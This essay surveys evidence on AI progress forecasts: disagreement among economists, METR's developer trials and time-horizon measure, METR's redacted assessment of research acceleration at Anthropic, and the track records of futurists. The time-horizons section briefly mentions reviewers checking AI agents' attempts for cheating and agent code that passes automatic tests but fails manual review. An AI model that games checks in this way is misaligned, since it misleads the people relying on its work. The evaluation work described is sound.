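To measure the sources of disagreement, Karger and colleagues extended the earlier formula that separates people's own uncertainty from disagreement between them. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one, which left two possibilities, and split the variance into four parts:

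- each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario
- disagreement between people about growth within a scenario
- each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen
- disagreement between people about how likely the scenarios are

They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. The standard deviations show how unsure each of them is about growth within a scenario:

| Forecaster | Scenario | Probability | Expected growth | Standard deviation |
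|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rapid | 40% | 8.0% | 0.9 |
| A | Slow or moderate | 60% | 2.0% | 0.6 |
| B | Rapid | 10% | 6.0% | 0.9 |
| B | Slow or moderate | 90% | 2.4% | 0.6 |

Together, A and B give rapid progress a 25% chance. Their combined growth forecast for that scenario is 7.6%, closer to A's figure because A considers the scenario four times as likely as B does. For the other scenario, their combined forecast is 2.24%. The difference is 5.36 percentage points, and its square is 28.7.

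The two probabilities, 40% and 10%, have a variance of 0.15², or 0.0225. Multiplying this by 28.7 gives 0.65, the part of the total variance that comes from disagreement about progress. Each person's own uncertainty about the scenario contributes 4.74, which is the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.165, multiplied by 28.7. Within the scenarios, uncertainty about growth adds 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6², or 0.47, and disagreement about growth adds 0.19. The total is 6.05, so disagreement about progress accounts for about 11% of it and disagreement about growth within a scenario for 3%.

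The real forecasts looked very different. For economists and AI experts together, the shares of the variance were:

| Source of variance | A and B | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 8% | 79.1% | 69.1% | 44.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 3% | 15.5% | 26.3% | 51.5% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
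| Disagreement about the scenario | 11% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Economists' own forecasts of growth in 2030 were similar. Their uncertainty within a scenario made up 78.7% of the variance, their disagreement within a scenario 16.1%, and differences between the scenarios the remaining 5.2%. That 5.2% includes both disagreement about AI progress and each economist's own uncertainty about it. For the experts as a whole, such uncertainty made up nearly all of the corresponding figure.

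Most of the variance in the 2030 forecasts therefore did not come from disagreement. When people disagreed, it was almost always about the economy within a given scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI. They contrast this with Cunningham (2025), who argued that forecasters broadly agree about those effects but disagree about whether such AI will arrive.

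Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Of the 16.1% that came from economists' disagreement within a scenario, 10.5 percentage points arose in the merged slow and moderate scenario, in which AI is not yet highly capable, and only 5.6 in the rapid one. Economists disagreed about the rapid scenario roughly three times as much as its low probability would suggest. But some of the disagreement in the merged scenario may be about AI progress, because an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress count as agreeing about the scenario, and any resulting difference in their growth forecasts counts as disagreement about effects. That category also includes differences about population, trade and anything else that influences growth.

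The forecasts for 2050 have a similar problem. The scenarios describe AI in 2030 but not how it changes over the following 20 years. Two people who assume the same level of AI in 2030 may expect very different systems by 2050, and the method again counts the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economic effects. This may be one reason why disagreement within a scenario was so much larger for 2050.

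Karger and colleagues also cut off the distributions of growth at 10% a year to limit the influence of extreme forecasts. Some AI experts expected growth well above that in the rapid scenario. The method can't distinguish them from people who expected 10%, even though this difference separates believers in explosive growth from most economists.

### How far the three studies agree

In all three studies, people disagreed substantially about what AI would do to the world even when they supposed the same advance in AI. In the 2023 project, they also disagreed about how quickly AI would advance. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at most cognitive work by 2100, but Rosenberg and colleagues list the time needed to reach AI far beyond human abilities in every relevant field as one of the main sources of disagreement. Whether a disagreement counts as one about progress or about effects depends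 on how advanced an AI people are asked to suppose. If participants had supposed an AI that was better than people at everything, including running factories and laboratories, some of their disagreement about effects might have disappeared, and the rest would be easier to interpret.

Two of the studies were also very small. METR surveyed eight experts, so the median was the average of the two middle answers, and one person changing their mind could have moved it noticeably. METR says that some of its figures are fragile because answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of their cruxes were not reliably better or worse than others once they allowed for chance. The large gap between the concerned and sceptical groups is more certain, because at the start the lowest estimate in the concerned group was 4% and the highest among the sceptics was 3%.

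The economic survey was larger, but Karger and colleagues kept answers from only 121 of the 4,866 experts they contacted, or about 2.5%. They adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, which barely changed the growth forecasts. They could not adjust for whether people with unusual views about AI were more or less likely to spend eight hours on a survey. In a separate panel survey in February 2026, the median economist gave the same rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the median in Karger and colleagues' survey. The later date may explain some of the difference, and the choice of economists the rest.

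The choice of participants especially affects the variance calculation, which can detect disagreement about progress only if the participants disagree about it. The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of between 7% and 20%. Forecasters who expect AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027 would give it a far higher probability. In the example, raising forecaster A's probability for the rapid scenario from 40% to 90%, with everything else unchanged, would increase the share of the variance due to disagreement about progress from 11% to 58%.

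None of the three studies recruited people because their timelines differed. The 2023 project chose people who disagreed about catastrophe, and the economic survey chose people mainly by profession. The Forecasting Research Institute was also involved in all three, so they share a method and some of its weaknesses. Researchers could ask the same conditional questions of people like Erdil and Kokotajlo, whose median dates for the automation of remote work were once 36 years apart. If they still gave very different economic forecasts when assuming the same AI arrived in the same year, that would be much better evidence that timelines are not the main source of disagreement among the people who build and study AI.

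## Measuring what AI does for programmers and AI companies today

Conditional forecasts start from the same imagined future AI, but people also disagree about the AI they already use. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate that its internal models make them about 12 times as productive. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI had raised the value of their work by a median factor of between 1.4 and 2. Researchers call the factor by which AI speeds up its users "uplift". Someone who believes uplift is already 12 will expect AI to take over AI research much sooner than someone who believes it is 2, even if they agree about everything that would follow.

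### A randomised trial in early 2025

Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe how long the same person would have taken over the same task without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 to address this problem. METR paid $150 an hour to 16 programmers who had worked on mature open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they already planned to do, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most of them used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in.

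Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterward they still thought it had cut the time by 20%. METR also asked specialists in economics and machine learning, who predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The trial is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, because it tested early-2025 tools on programmers who knew their code so well that an assistant could add little. It remains useful as evidence that self-reports can be unreliable, since the programmers had done the work themselves and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

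One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If others did the same, the 19% figure may not represent their work as a whole. Holding back tasks would not explain their mistaken predictions, which were about the tasks they did submit.

### Why the repeat trial failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

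Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.8 hours with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 42.4 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the programmer submits only the first eight, the trial will measure a saving of 4%.

The real trial found a time saving of 4% among the new recruits (with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower) and 18% among the returning programmers (38% faster to 9% slower). METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. It adds that only a minority of programmers and tasks seem to be missing from the trial, which limits the bias.

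METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Programmers running several AI agents at once could not say how long each task had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

These trials become less reliable as AI becomes more useful, because the people who gain most from it are the least willing to work without it. METR has considered randomising programmers instead of tasks, so that each person would use AI for everything or nothing. Programmers would then have less reason to withhold tasks, but even more enthusiasts might refuse to take part. Shorter experiments with higher pay might work better.

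### Surveys and lines of code

Without a trustworthy trial, people must rely on indirect evidence. Respondents to METR's May survey thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected this to rise to 2.5 by March 2027. But in March 2025, METR was running a trial that found AI slowed programmers down. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the trial's participants had also been sure that AI was helping them.

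Companies' surveys of their own staff have similar weaknesses. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey had too few respondents, and answer options that were too coarse, to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence.

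Counting output avoids asking people's opinions but doesn't show what the output is worth. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and concluded that AI coding agents must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive overall. Others at METR draw different conclusions from the same figure.

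### How METR measures time horizons

METR also tests AI systems working alone. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so it reflects the task's difficulty rather than how long the AI runs. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

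METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. METR then fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

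*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the AI has an 89% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 9% chance of completing an 80-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is 2 hours.

Tasks that take a person the same amount of time can differ a lot in how hard they are for an AI model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

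METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that the best time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a little over threefold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

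The figures are less certain for long tasks, which are expensive to time. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The harder tasks in the November report were meant to extend that range.

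### Time horizons and real work

One dispute is about what the scale measures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes the assumption held up fairly well, so Fithian's finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent growth from 1 hour to 27.

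Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do. If that is right, two people could accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about whether AI has improved a lot or a little.

A more practical objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check. METR says an eight-hour time horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in a day than what an experienced employee could. It also expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. When its staff gave an AI agent tasks from the 2025 trial, the agent's code often passed automatic tests but very rarely passed manual review, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

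Some of the November tests went beyond checkable tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter for forecasts because research depends on such judgement, for example in choosing which idea to pursue. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

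Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does far better on tests than on real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI does their own employees' work. Naam compared these data with time horizons he estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. At an 80% success rate, his estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. His estimate for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes.

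That seriously challenges the idea that time horizons show the length of job that AI can take over. It is weaker evidence about METR's own measurements, because Naam converted scores from a different index. Critics also told him that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect AI would have no 80% time horizon.

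### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI is speeding up the development of better AI, which neither tests nor surveys show directly. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

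On 5 November it published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The published calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the results:

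| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. It could also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and that the best models now score so highly on some of Anthropic's benchmarks that there is little room left to measure improvement.

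METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other things besides AI had contributed in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (if the contributions are multiplied together) or 1.8 (if they are added). Lifland and colleagues use 1.7, and the estimate was the main reason they brought their forecasts forward.

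Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Effective compute grows through more hardware and better algorithms, and she assumes that AI is speeding up only algorithmic progress. If each used to add one unit of growth a year and hardware still does, algorithms must add three to double the total from two to four. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour speeds up, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour.

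Cotra first arrives at a range of about four to nine, then settles on roughly ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Her estimate is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but she calls it very uncertain. Under the simple assumptions above, METR's lower figure of 1.3 would require researchers to work about 2.6 times as fast, and its upper figure of 3 would require 25 times. People who accept METR's whole range can therefore still disagree by a factor of about ten on how much AI helps a researcher.

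### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the published assessment, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about what might slow research down. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR could reveal that the evidence existed and that its conclusions depended on it, but even Cotra has not seen the full version.

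Public evidence had been harder to interpret. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, but mostly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend.

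Anthropic's public and private statements have also differed. In its public risk report that August, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. After reading both versions, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July, but people who read only the public version could not have known how close the decision was.

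Under Aumann's theorem, people who keep their evidence secret and share only their probabilities can still end up agreeing, but each must know how the other arrived at a figure. Suppose Ann and Bob both start at 50% on whether AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, and METR then concludes that it has. Ann thinks METR would reach that conclusion 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and she moves to 80%. Bob worries that METR depends on companies' goodwill for access, so he puts those chances at 60% and 40% and moves only to 60%. An evaluator who also started at 50% but saw data 20 times as likely under a doubling would move to 95%, and all three would have updated correctly.

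Bob's worry has some basis. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. But METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which an evaluator mainly interested in pleasing the company would probably have avoided.

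Seeing the data would not guarantee agreement either. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. But outsiders can't check whether they would have interpreted it differently. They also can't treat everyone who became more worried in November as independent evidence, because Cotra and Lifland and colleagues were reacting to the same report. Mowshowitz changed his mind less because he had already given a lot of weight to company staff's public statements.

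People also rely on evidence from different companies. Naam bases his case for slow progress on OpenAI and Google, and leaves out Anthropic because it has published less. He praises OpenAI's openness and calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible. If Anthropic is well ahead, as some of his critics suggest, both he and METR could be right about the companies they studied. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the same kind of data as OpenAI.

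### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can also share what they know, if their employer allows it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

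The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A company can want its researchers to talk to an outside evaluator and still have rules about what they may disclose and how. Judging whether OpenAI applied such rules fairly would require knowing what the researchers shared, what they had permission to share, and how the company had treated similar cases. Employees may become more cautious whichever side is right, because they can't be sure what they are allowed to disclose. METR's work at Anthropic relied partly on interviews with staff, and interviews are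 less informative when people are afraid to speak freely.

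## Earlier long-range forecasts and how they turned out

Even with full access to AI companies' evidence, outsiders would have to extrapolate from it, often by ten years or more. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) relied on long-range forecasts when it chose grants, so it wanted to know whether anyone can make them well. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, looked for old forecasts that somebody had checked.

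Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found few earlier long-range forecasts and learned little from most of them. We can check a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, but not a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would come into use between 1972 and 1988, because the forecasters didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so we usually can't check their calibration.

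Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, cite one of the few systematic studies of technology forecasts. In it, 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did. Muehlhauser paid the study's researchers for a follow-up on long-range forecasts, and found its results hard to interpret too. Nobody knew how difficult the original predictions had been, so a low success rate could reflect poor judgement or difficult questions.

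### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected books of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had eight experts grade the whole list, which avoids the usual problem of people remembering only the best or worst predictions.

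In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) describes how each expert rated every prediction from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the expert wonder what the authors were thinking. A 3 meant "not yet". Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. The best predictions included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, while the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

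Kahn and Wiener said they would probably endorse 90–95% of the 100 predictions on their list. They followed it with 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would bet at odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities of 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they must have given each of the first 100 more than 83%. Without the second list, they could have meant only that most of the innovations had a good chance.

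Kahn and Wiener were extremely overconfident. In laboratory studies, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of their answer to a fairly hard factual question are right 70–80% of the time. If Kahn and Wiener gave each of their 100 innovations a 92% chance and 45 happened, their Brier score was about 0.47 (lower is better). Giving every innovation a 50% chance would have scored 0.25.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the second person didn't have to come up with the list. Choosing 100 inventions of which 45 will exist in 33 years may take considerable insight, even if the people who chose them greatly misjudged how much insight they had.

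### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century, and critics asked how well earlier thinkers had predicted the future. He hired Arb Research to check the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction rather than their forecasts. He chose them because he vaguely remembered people calling them the "Big Three".

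Arb searched 475 files containing about a third of the writers' nonfiction and ignored their stories. It marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. He leaves ambiguous cases and near misses out of the hit rate. The fifth column below shows what happens if they count as wrong:

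| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate if those count as wrong | Karnofsky's hit rate | His rate for difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 35% | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 40% | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 28% | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition. He wrongly expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky rated Asimov's forecasting record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He concluded that their combined record was "mediocre" but not "hopeless", and that people who had spent thousands of hours on AI forecasts should do at least as well as novelists guessing casually.

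Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Undated predictions suit Karnofsky's purpose, which was to show that people can foresee what kinds of technology will come. They are much weaker support for a forecast of when AI will reach some level, because a prediction with no deadline has longer to come true.

### What counts as a prediction, and what counts as a hit

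A software engineer who graded a different group of futurists reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and read their predictions literally. Ray Kurzweil, famous for predicting rapid technological acceleration, got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, and the business writer Patrick Dixon got 10%. Most of the others had made predictions that were too vague to grade or were about dates still to come.

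The engineer also looked at Arb's data and thought some of the statements didn't belong in it. Arb had scored Asimov as right for saying that the consequences of waste and pollution would become "more apparent and unbearable with time". The engineer would have left this out because it only says that an existing trend will continue. Arb also gave full marks to a statement that society "may well" use computers to foster human creativity. The engineer would have excluded that too, because it wouldn't be false even if society never did so.

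Kurzweil's score also depends heavily on how the ratings of his predictions are combined. Volunteers rated 105 of his 1999 predictions about 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Of all their votes, 12% were "true", but volunteers chose which predictions to rate, so predictions with more votes count more in that figure. When the votes for each prediction are averaged instead, only 3 of the 105 round to "true" and 32 round to "false". Karnofsky used the volunteers' ratings and called Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

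The results also depend on which forecasters are studied. The engineer accepted that, even under stricter grading, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still do significantly better than the futurists he studied. Those futurists often used exponential trends to put specific dates on bold claims. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. In the United States it had been rising by about 0.2 years annually.

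Strict grading seems right for judging whether to trust someone's dates, but it treats a technology that arrives five years late the same as one that never arrives. Anyone who predicted the year of human-level AI decades in advance, to within five years, would have done very well. Karnofsky's looser grading is more informative for deciding whether to prepare for a technology at all. He and the engineer agree that futurists have tended to be far too confident.

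The engineer found better records among people who knew a subject in depth, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his nine predictions about computing right. But the engineer picked these people because he remembered them as accurate, so their success is weak evidence that expertise helps. A fairer test would give experts and non-experts the same precise questions before anyone knew the answers.

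### Political forecasts after 25 years

Philip Tetlock began a test of long-range forecasts in 1988, although he expected little from it. He later wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitical or economic events ten years ahead, beyond the very obvious. His 25-year questions had resolved by 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the study.

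Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly declare and test nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions in 40 cases. People counted as experts if they worked on the subject professionally. The table gives average Brier scores, with a comparison to someone who always predicted the frequency with which the changes turned out to happen:

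| Question | Frequency | Experts | Non-experts | Always predicting the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

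The last column is a demanding standard, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known those frequencies. In 25-year forecasts, nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test weapons and 9% to the others. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports that, given one country from each group, experts would rank the two correctly about 97% of the time and non-experts 89%. Expertise in borders gave no advantage at any horizon.

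So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues claim little more than that, because they chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance. The nuclear result depends on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero.

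A single event could also have reversed the experts' advantage on a related question. In 1997 nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and non-experts gave 13%. The experts scored better because nobody did. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if someone had, the experts' combined score for the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. The two groups estimated almost the same risk for the next hundred years, 40% and 42%, so the experts' better record doesn't help us choose between their views. The 2022 tournament on existential risk had a similar problem.

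AI has changed quickly, but some of the things that drive it have changed steadily for decades. Kahn wrote in 1967 that large, long-term trends are much easier to project than sequences of unique events. The price of computing is one such trend, and Open Philanthropy's best-known AI forecast tried to use it to estimate when transformative AI would arrive.

### How the biological anchors report gets a date

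Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when someone would be able to afford to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computation this would take. She therefore made several estimates of how much computation biology had used to produce human intelligence, and called each one an anchor.

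The lowest anchor is a human lifetime. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in its first billion seconds, or 32 years. Cotra raised this to about 10^28 for an AI trained with the methods of 2020, because she expected such an AI to learn much less efficiently than people do. The highest anchor is evolution. She estimated that our ancestors' nervous systems had performed about 10^41 operations since the first neurons appeared.

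Three anchors in between assume an AI that does about as much computation per second as a brain and learns by methods like today's. They differ in how long the AI must act before it finds out whether it did well. An AI that needs an hour to learn what it could otherwise learn in a second takes 3,600 times as much computation to train. A sixth anchor assumes that the AI has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the six anchors and kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains.

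She then estimated how quickly developers would close the gap between the computation they could afford and the computation they needed:

- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until they reached a limit.
- The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and then fall more slowly.
- The largest training budget would reach about $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to 1% of the output of the largest economy.

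A simplified example shows how these trends produce a date. Suppose we know that training would take 10^34 operations with the algorithms of 2025, and that a dollar buys 10^18 operations that year. The need halves every two years, and prices and budgets follow Cotra's early trends:

| Year | Budget | Operations per dollar | Operations a developer can afford | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
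| 2025 | $1 billion | 1.0 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^34 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 1.6 × 10^19 | 5.1 × 10^29 | 3.1 × 10^32 |
| 2041 | $256 billion | 8.4 × 10^19 | 2.2 × 10^31 | 3.9 × 10^31 |
| 2042 | $362 billion | 1.1 × 10^20 | 4.0 × 10^31 | 2.8 × 10^31 |

The two curves cross between 2041 and 2042. In 2025 the developer can afford only a ten-millionth of what it needs, a gap of about 23 doublings. Better algorithms contribute 0.5 doublings a year, falling prices 0.4 and growing budgets 0.5. At the combined rate of 1.4 doublings a year, the gap closes in a little under 17 years.

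Cotra did not know how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so she used a probability distribution over the amount. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that a developer could afford the required amount by then. The median was about 2050. Karnofsky's essay *AI Timelines* (not the 2023 dialogue of that name) summarises her results as more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

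The essay also describes an Open Philanthropy report that based its forecast only on how long people had been trying to build transformative AI and how much effort they had put in, not on brains. It gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. The two reports' estimates are fairly close for the near future but differ fourfold for 2100, so most of the confidence that transformative AI would arrive by then came from the anchors and the trends.

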